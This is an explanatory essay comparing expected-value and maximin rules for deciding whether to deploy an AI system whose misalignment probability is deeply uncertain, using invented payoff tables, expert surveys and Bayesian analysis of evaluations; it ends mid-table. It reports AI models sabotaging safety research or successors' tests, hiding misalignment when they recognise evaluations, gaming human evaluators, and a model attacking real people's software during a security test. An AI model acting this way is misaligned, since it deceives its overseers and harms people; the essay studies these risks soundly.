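# Maximin or expected value: choosing a decision rule when the probability of AI misalignment is deeply uncertain

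## What is being decided, and what do the competing rules say?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it has goals or dispositions that its developers did not intend and that could lead it to cause harm. Before a developer deploys a new system, someone has to judge whether deployment is safe, which depends in part on whether the system is misaligned. No test can yet establish whether it is, so the assessor has to choose without knowing. Decision theory studies how to make choices of this kind.

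Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Expected value weighs each possible outcome by its probability. Maximin ignores probabilities and compares the options only by their worst outcomes. The two rules can lead to opposite actions when the possible harm is very large and people dispute its probability. Misalignment is such a case, because informed people put the risk anywhere from about one in a million to more than one in three.

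### How a system comes to be misaligned

Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it in response to data and feedback, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes two ways this training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the system learns to pursue an imperfect stand-in for what people wanted. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to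 the old place.

A coin-collecting agent endangers nobody, because misalignment leads to serious harm only if the system also has the ability to do damage and a setting that lets it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into means, opportunity and motive. Means covers what the system is technically able to do, including whether it could act without anyone noticing. Opportunity covers what its permissions and the monitoring around it would allow. Motive covers whether it is inclined to cause harm, and includes misalignment. "Motive" here describes a tendency in the system's behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

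Misalignment and loss of control are distinct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also keep an unaligned one in check. Researchers dispute whether any measures would be sufficient for a highly capable system. Because some might be, a developer can consider releasing a system with safety measures as an option between releasing it freely and not releasing it.

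### Stipulating misalignment and estimating it

An assessor can handle the question of motive in two ways. One is to stipulate misalignment, which means assuming for the purpose of the assessment that the system has harmful goals, without estimating how likely this is. The assessor then examines only means and opportunity, such as whether the system could sabotage the company's research if it tried, and whether the monitoring would catch it. A bank does much the same when it requires two signatures on a large transfer without judging whether either employee is honest.

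The other way is to estimate how likely the system is to have harmful goals, as a probability, a range or a verbal likelihood. This requires evidence about the system's inclinations. Delaney and colleagues list several kinds, including "honeypot" tests, in which the system appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer, and logs of misbehaviour during ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report initial evidence against a propensity for such sabotage in Opus 4.5 Preview, a model from Anthropic, but add that the tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

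Risk estimates can be verbal or more mathematical. In one assessment, Anthropic described the overall risk as "Very low, but higher than for previous models." The risk was that a model many powerful organisations rely on would take harmful actions on its own. A later Anthropic report, according to the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, defines a quantity for the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations before any mitigation. Both assessments depend on the probability of misalignment and on how much damage would follow.

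The same assessment can use both approaches. Delaney and colleagues want developers to present evidence on means, motive and opportunity together, so that the case for safety still holds if one part fails. They expect that arguments from a lack of means will fail as models improve. They think arguments about motive will matter most in the long run, because controls alone would be a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model. If they are right, stipulation can postpone the question of how likely misalignment is, but a developer who keeps building more capable systems will eventually have to answer it.

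Both approaches still need a decision rule. An assessor who assumes the system is misaligned and finds that it could do damage must still decide how much benefit is worth giving up to prevent that damage. One who instead estimates a probability, such as one in a thousand, must decide whether it is low enough.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for chances that they cannot. With a risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. Uncertainty arises when people cannot form such a group because the situation is close to unique.

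Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for these.

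Neither economist entirely excluded probabilities from decisions of the uncertain kind. Knight held that for someone facing a single case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person forms an opinion, expresses it as so many chances out of so many, and acts on it as on any other probability. He also thought that hardly any decision stands alone, except one that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. In his view, a person's attitude ought to depend on the size of the stakes and how often similar choices recur, as well as on the odds.

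Keynes observed that people who must act behave as if they had multiplied each prospective advantage by its probability and added the results. To do this, they treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, trust that existing opinion has summed up the prospects correctly, or copy the majority. He described this habit without admiring it, and warned that judgments with so flimsy a foundation were liable to sudden and violent change.

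Deep uncertainty is the modern term for a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly, to include situations in which the parties lack an agreed model of how the system works or an agreed way of valuing the outcomes. Arguments about AI involve all three kinds of disagreement, but disagreement about probabilities is the easiest to isolate, and it is the one that separates expected value from maximin.

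The probability of misalignment is deeply uncertain both because evidence is limited and because experts disagree. No developer has a long series of comparable systems, each eventually shown to be aligned or misaligned, from which to estimate a frequency. Tests are an imperfect substitute. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines what happens when companies turn their research over to AI agents, cites evidence that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI systems also vary widely, according to the expert report summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

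### Expected value and maximin

Both rules start from the same three inputs, which the econometrician Charles Manski sets out in general form in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). They are a list of the available options, a list of "states of nature" (the ways the world might turn out to be), and a payoff v(a, i) for each option a in each state i.

An option is dominated if another option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, but choosing among the remaining options is harder.

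The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. With n states, whose probabilities p₁ to pₙ add up to one:

EV(a) = p₁ × v(a, 1) + p₂ × v(a, 2) + … + pₙ × v(a, n)

The rule is to pick the option with the highest total. The probabilities can be observed frequencies or subjective degrees of belief in each state, but the decision maker must be able to supply ones they find credible.

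Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best. It takes two steps. For each option, find the lowest payoff in any state:

worst(a) = the minimum of v(a, 1), v(a, 2), …, v(a, n)

The decision maker then picks the option with the highest worst(a). Neither step uses a probability, so the rule can still be used when nobody can supply one.

Unlike maximin in this strict sense, what safety engineers usually mean by a worst-case standard still uses probabilities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI testing, which reports average performance, with the aim of limiting both the probability and the size of the worst outcomes. Its model is nuclear regulation, where the authorities require several independent layers of protection and also quantify the remaining risk.

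### A developer with three options

Suppose a developer has finished training a system and can deploy it with ordinary safeguards (D), deploy it with heavy safeguards (S), or withhold it (W). The system is either aligned or misaligned, and p is the probability that it is misaligned. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units and invented for illustration.

| Option | Payoff if aligned | Payoff if misaligned | Expected value | Worst payoff |
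|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: deploy, ordinary safeguards | 100 | −10,000 | 100 − 10,100p | −10,000 |
| S: deploy, heavy safeguards | 80 | −60 | 80 − 140p | −60 |
| W: withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system is aligned, deploying it with ordinary safeguards (D) brings the developer and everyone else 100 units of benefit. Heavy safeguards (S) slow the work down and reduce the benefit to 80. If the system is misaligned, ordinary safeguards allow a disaster with a loss of 10,000 units, while heavy safeguards limit the loss to 60, assuming they mostly work. Withholding the system (W) yields zero in either case. No option dominates another, because D is best if the system is aligned, W is best if it is misaligned, and S beats W in the aligned case and D in the misaligned one.

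The expected-value column follows from the formula. For D, the aligned payoff of 100 has probability 1 − p and the misaligned payoff of −10,000 has probability p, so

EV(D) = 100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p = 100 − 10,100p

and the same steps give 80 − 140p for S. Let the people advising the developer disagree about p, with estimates that run from one in a million to 0.2, or one in five.

The most optimistic adviser puts p at one in a million. At that probability, the chance of disaster lowers the expected value of D by about a hundredth of a unit, to 99.9899. The expected value of S is 79.99986, and that of W is zero. D is therefore the best choice under the expected value rule, by a margin of just under 20 units over S.

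Maximin picks W, because the worst payoffs are −10,000, −60 and 0, and the highest of these is 0. The choice would be the same using the most pessimistic adviser's estimate of p, or one a hundred times lower than the optimist's, because the comparison doesn't use p. Maximin requires only that misalignment remain on the list of possible states. So a developer who fully accepts the optimist's figure would deploy with ordinary safeguards under expected value but withhold the system under maximin.

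### What the example leaves out

A single column for "misaligned" combines very different failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threatening messages nobody had intended. That counts as misalignment, but it is very different from covert sabotage by a system with access to its developer's training machinery. Each kind would need its own probability and payoffs. The payoffs would also depend on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what resources the system can reach and which actions it has permission to take. Some failures may be missing from any list. Manski states that decision theory deals only with states the decision maker has thought of, which limits both expected value and maximin.

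The table also describes a single decision, whereas real developers decide repeatedly and can learn from one deployment before the next, or reverse a decision that looks mistaken. Delaney and colleagues recommend at least a quarterly report on the models that a company uses internally, and a comprehensive update within 14 days if something significantly undermines the existing case for safety. Repetition can also make matters worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents that carry out AI research sabotage the tests of their successors, and the company then unknowingly deploys a more capable misaligned system. In that case, p in the next decision depends on what the developer chose in this one.

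The table also leaves out other developers. It assigns W a value of zero even if a rival releases a similar system a month later. Anthropic's risk model, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it, includes separate pathways for catastrophic harm inside other AI organisations and inside major governments. Delaney and colleagues would judge a model used inside a company by the risk it adds to that of AI systems already available to the public. The zero for W is similarly best read as a baseline for measuring what this one system adds or takes away, and the world may still be dangerous if the developer withholds it.

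## How far apart are the estimates, and why do they not converge?

The estimates ranging from one in a million to more than one in three are forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In the developer's table, p is the narrower probability that one particular system is misaligned. Writers on AI risk often conflate such quantities. This explains some of the disagreement, but a very large gap remains even among people who answered the same question.

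### Three different probabilities

Besides p, the developer needs the probability that a catastrophe follows if the system is misaligned. Call this c. It depends on what the system is able to do and on the safeguards around it, so heavy safeguards can lower c while leaving p as it was. Multiplying the two gives the risk that this system causes a catastrophe through misalignment:

risk from one system = p × c

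The overall probability of AI catastrophe is much broader because it covers every system that any developer releases over several decades, and it usually includes disasters in which people misuse AI or trust it with a task it does badly.

Most published numbers are estimates of this overall probability, which is not enough to determine p. Suppose the overall risk from misalignment this century is 3%, and 100 systems contribute to it equally and independently. Each system then carries a risk of about 0.03%. Two people who agree on these figures could still differ a thousandfold on p, because one could put p at 0.03% and think misalignment is certain to cause catastrophe, while the other could put p at 30% and think misalignment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it.

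The payoffs in the developer's table already include c. The loss of 10,000 from a misaligned system with ordinary safeguards can represent an average, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 100,000 and otherwise no loss. An adviser who thinks that misaligned systems rarely cause disasters should therefore reduce the loss and leave p unchanged.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 by assigning a probability to each step, as listed in Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. He assigned 65% to people being able to build highly capable systems that plan and act strategically, and 80% to there being strong incentives to build and deploy them. He assigned 40% to it being much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build flawed ones that still look attractive, and 65% to some deployed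 systems seeking power in ways that do great damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and their product is about 14%. His estimate for existential catastrophe was 5%, which implies that damage on this scale would lead to existential catastrophe a little more than a third of the time. Even the 40% figure, which is closest in meaning to p, concerns a difficulty facing the whole field, so it is weak evidence about any single model.

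Estimates of p for actual models come mostly from their developers, who usually give them in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates undetected severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely".

### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing survey of AI forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its expert members as 339 people from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked panellists how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.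 The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

A second set of estimates comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%.

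The most closely studied disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. About half were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the others were experts in various risks, including about 30 in AI.

| Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median estimate |
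|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |
| Panel experts, mid-2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| Panel experts, mid-2026, rapid progress | Same | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% |
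| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 0.38% |

Some of the differences between rows arise because the questions differed. Permanent disempowerment can happen without mass death, and one summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The summit question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, while the others covered only AI. The 2026 panel figures are conditional on how fast AI progresses, so an expert's overall estimate would fall between the two figures, depending on how likely that expert thinks rapid progress is.

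The estimates also depend on who answered. The summit attracted people who had already decided to devote their careers to existential risk, and a critic in the discussion of the results thought the guest list represented perhaps 30% of thinking about such risks. The median of 25% is good evidence of this group's beliefs but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the general public. Most forecasters expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They disagreed about whether damage would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier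 disasters to lead to protective rules.

Medians also hide most of the spread. In one tabulation of the tournament forecasts, the 5th percentile for AI extinction by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high. The tabulation leaves out seven people who answered zero, and including them would lower the 5th percentile to zero or very close to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

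Some of the extreme figures may reflect the way people express small chances. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, cites a survey of 912 college graduates that the institute ran alongside the tournament. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. The institute introduced the examples and the new format together, so their separate effects are unknown. An institute employee thought that tournament participants were less susceptible, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested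 this on them.

### Why debate changed so few minds

The tournament's organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, but few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the discussion below that announcement, several participants blamed the format. The tournament's debates took place through written comments, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for most replies and forgetting the details by then. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Live conversation in smaller groups might have worked better.

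Other results suggest that the format does not fully explain the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) The assumption reduced the gap from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the gap does not come from superforecasters expecting advanced AI to arrive later than experts did.

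The teams' written arguments suggest that this source was mainly disagreement over c. Apart from timing, the teams concentrated on whether an advanced AI could plausibly kill nearly everyone. Doubters thought that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people in remote places would survive, and that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that people would hand it critical systems because doing so would be efficient. Misalignment was a secondary topic, argued for example over whether safety research was keeping pace with AI development. The tournament's headline numbers are therefore weaker evidence of disagreement over p than they appear.

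Near-term events may not narrow the gap much either. The institute found that the most and least concerned forecasters agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect much the same events over the next few years, those events will give neither much reason to move towards the other.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Experts in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected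 it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

Many respondents knew little about the arguments for concern. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

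Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophic AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from considered disagreement. Field's survey cannot establish this, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature. Participants who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). About 10% of those contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Field also gave each participant a short reading, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed with any of them. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the warnings should have had more effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

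### Do the probabilities rest on anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic explanation of why the estimates do not converge. In their view, the available evidence does not support any particular number. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

An inductive estimate relies on records of similar past events, as Knight's measurable risks do. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

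A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how the event would happen. Asteroid impacts are one of the few catastrophes that can be estimated this way. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. No comparable model connects the design of an AI system to the fate of humanity.

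That leaves subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record, which might lead people to trust a forecaster's judgment, cannot show whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1% even if the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred.

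On those events, the honest forecaster scores about 0.01 better on average under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth. After N forecasts, luck makes average scores vary by roughly the square root of 0.1/N. To detect the advantage, this variation must fall well below one ten-thousandth, which takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion.

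The tournament's organisers tried to avoid the long wait for results by rewarding people who accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction. Hadshar warns against giving this pattern too much weight, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

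Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities. Numbers are easier to compare and revise than words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently. The defenders add that forecasting has worked for events without a clear comparison class. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and about 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February.

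Defenders of numerical estimates also argue that stating probabilities as numbers shows what would change a person's mind. Suppose a sceptic puts AI extinction at one in a million, a worried colleague puts it at 10%, and an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the colleague 80%. In the original version of this example, the sceptic moves to one in a thousand and the colleague to 10.2%. The sceptic's jump is too large, because an event that someone thought 1% likely can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 100. The sceptic can therefore go no higher than one in ten thousand without admitting that the first estimate was wrong. The example still supports the defenders, because readers could not see the mistake without the numbers, but it also shows how easily people mishandle very small probabilities.

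The reply shows that probabilities are useful for stating and comparing beliefs, but it does not answer the objection about track records. The Ukraine question was settled within weeks, after a visible military build-up. A forecaster's good record on such questions does not show that they can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk of something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They direct their argument at governments, which owe the public a justification when they restrict people's freedom. A developer choosing among D, S and W may therefore use an estimate of p that a regulator could not defend in public, though a regulator would still have to consider the people outside the company who share the risk. Using expected value also requires a way to combine conflicting estimates, which is a separate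 problem.

### What a passed test can show

The developer has one advantage over someone forecasting extinction in 2100, which is that the system exists and testers can examine it. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a passed test on p. Let a be the share of aligned models that would pass and m the share of misaligned models that would pass. Then

probability of misalignment after a pass = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × a)

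Passing a test is strong evidence of alignment only if few misaligned models would also pass. For example, p, the probability of misalignment, might start at 10%, with a test that 99% of aligned models pass. If only 10% of misaligned models pass, a passed test lowers p to 1.1% (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.891)). If 90% of misaligned models pass, it provides almost no evidence, and p falls only to 9.2% (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.891)).

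| Estimate of p before the test | After a pass, if 10% of misaligned models pass | After a pass, if 90% of misaligned models pass |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 18.5% |

The top and bottom rows are the most optimistic and most pessimistic of the developer's advisers. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of misalignment by m/a for everyone who accepts the same pass rates, so even after the stronger test the pessimist's odds are still 250,000 times the optimist's. A long series of passes on good tests would still resolve the disagreement in practice, because even the pessimist's figure would become tiny. Ten passes on the weaker test would lower a 10% estimate to about 4% if the tests were independent, but that is unlikely because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

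The result then depends on m, which nobody has measured for models with hidden harmful goals. A misaligned model that detects that it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a misaligned model behaved well in all such cases and passed 10% of the time otherwise, it would pass about 96.4% of tests, and a pass would lower the developer's estimate only from 10% to 9.8%.

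That is a pessimistic reading, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour, and an aligned model might notice a test just as often. Anthropic's audit of the model came closer to measuring the effect. An automated judge looked for transcripts in which the model's internal states showed that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. If 43% were the share of tests in which a misaligned model hid its goals, a pass would lower a 10% probability of misalignment to about 5%. The evidence is compatible with a passed test halving the risk or hardly changing it.

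Failures are more informative than passes. If 90% of misaligned models and 99% of aligned ones pass, a single failure raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 53%. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing a failure on the grounds that the model thought the situation was simulated. They studied an incident in July 2026 in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In replays, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

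## What does expected value recommend when the probability is so uncertain?

Expected value requires a probability of misalignment, and neither surveys nor tests provide one that everybody accepts. Defenders of the rule reply that people who have to choose cannot avoid acting on some probability, so they should state it. They can add that the best choice often stays the same across a wide range of probabilities.

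### Why use a probability at all?

The best-known argument for putting a probability on everything comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Savage did not start from the idea that people have probabilities in their heads. He started from their preferences among options and listed conditions that he thought rational preferences would meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets them out formally. In plain words, they are roughly these:

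- A person can rank any two options, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If two options have the same outcome in some state, that state makes no difference to the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- The ranking of outcomes does not depend on which state occurs.
- The event a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
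- The person is not indifferent between all options.
- If a person prefers one option to another, adding a terrible outcome to the preferred option does not reverse the preference, provided that the outcome is improbable enough.

A further, technical condition covers options with infinitely many possible outcomes.

*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates the sure-thing principle with a race between three horses. Suppose someone prefers a bet that pays $100 if horse A wins to one that pays $100 if horse B wins. They should still prefer the first bet if both also pay $100 when horse C wins, because this adds the same payout to each.

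Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if they had given every state a single probability and every outcome a value, then picked the option with the highest expected value. The theorem covers unknown facts as well as chance events. Pawitan and Lee note that it applies even to a race that has already finished, as long as the bettor doesn't know who won. The developer is in a similar position, because the system is already either aligned or misaligned when someone has to decide whether to deploy it.

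Many people knowingly break the sure-thing principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, people often prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so the principle forbids this combination of preferences. People defend it by saying that certainty is worth paying for. A developer who would give up far more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 34% to 33% has the same attitude.

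The last condition on the list matters most for catastrophic risks. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death in exchange for $10, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small chance of a fatal accident. Maximin violates the condition because it ranks D last for its possible loss of 10,000, however improbable that loss is.

Savage's conditions require only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. The adviser who puts p at one in a million can satisfy all of them, and so can the one who puts it at 0.2. The theorem therefore supports using a probability without showing which one to use.

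Another argument, based on behaviour, does not depend on Savage's conditions. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) takes it from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Someone who insists that nobody can estimate the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but takes the subway anyway, is acting as if the chance were negligible.

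In principle, bets can turn this uncertainty into a number. In an example from Pawitan and Lee, John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election, and Patrick then decides which of them buys and which sells. John can protect himself only by naming a price he thinks is fair whether he buys or sells, so a price of $25 means he gives the candidate a 25% chance of winning. Prices that break the rules of probability expose him to a certain loss, known as a Dutch book. If he paid $30 for a ticket on "misaligned" and $80 for one on "aligned", he would spend $110 and get back $100 whichever turned out to be true.

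Phillips-Robins argues that declining such bets, the obvious response, doesn't avoid a decision, because doing nothing is also a choice. For the developer, doing nothing is W. Sceptics such as the political theorist Jon Elster reply that the probability people give when asked for one may be worthless. A political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins thinks we should respond by making better estimates, since the intuitions behind precautionary rules suffer from the same biases.

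### The probabilities at which the decision changes

The developer may not need a precise estimate. A break-even probability is the value of p at which two options have equal expected value. For D and S:

100 − 10,100p = 80 − 140p

20 = 9,960p

p ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%

For S and W, setting 80 − 140p equal to zero gives p ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

| Probability of misalignment | Option with the highest expected value |
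|---|---|
| Below about 0.2% (1 in 500) | D: deploy with ordinary safeguards |
| Between about 0.2% and 57% | S: deploy with heavy safeguards |
| Above about 57% | W: withhold |

More generally, if a move to a safer option gives up a benefit g when the system is aligned and avoids a loss l when it is misaligned, the break-even probability is g / (g + l). Moving from D to S gives up 20 and avoids 9,940, so the break-even probability is again 20/9,960.

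A dispute about p matters to the decision only if the estimates fall on different sides of one of these thresholds. Advisers who say one in a million and one in a thousand disagree by a factor of a thousand, but both should choose D. Advisers who say 1% and 50% should both choose S. Advisers who say 0.1% and 0.3% disagree only by a factor of three, but they should choose differently.

The original advisers, who put p at one in a million and 0.2, do fall on opposite sides of the lower threshold, but they can narrow their argument to whether p is above one in 500. That is easier to settle than the exact value of p, but still not easy. The threshold lies between one in a million and 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor showed that it is very hard to tell those two figures apart using a forecaster's track record.

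Choosing the wrong option near a threshold matters little because the options are almost equally good there. Further away, one mistake can be much worse than the other. Choosing S instead of D loses just under 20 units if p is really one in a million, while choosing D instead of S loses 1,972 units if p is really 0.2.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs, which people also dispute. If a disaster under ordinary safeguards caused a loss of 100,000 units rather than 10,000, the developer should switch from D to S at about 0.02%. If the loss were 1,000, the developer should switch at about 2%. If a misaligned system could do 600 units of damage despite the heavy safeguards, rather than 60, the upper threshold would fall from 57% to 12%, and the pessimistic adviser should withhold the system.

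An observer could also work backwards from a developer's choice to the probabilities that would justify it. A developer who declines to estimate p and deploys with ordinary safeguards acts as if p were below 0.2%. This inference is a useful challenge to anyone who claims to have avoided estimating p, but it does not show what they believe. For example, a developer who withholds the system because of maximin acts as if p were above 57%, but may think it is far lower.

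### Combining the advisers' estimates

Expected value in its standard form needs a single probability, though some decision theorists would keep the advisers' estimates apart as a set. The most familiar way to combine the two estimates is the arithmetic mean, their sum divided by two. A common alternative is the geometric mean, the square root of their product. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and convert the result back into a probability.

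| Method | Combined p | Expected value of D | Expected value of S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.1 | −910 | 66 | S |
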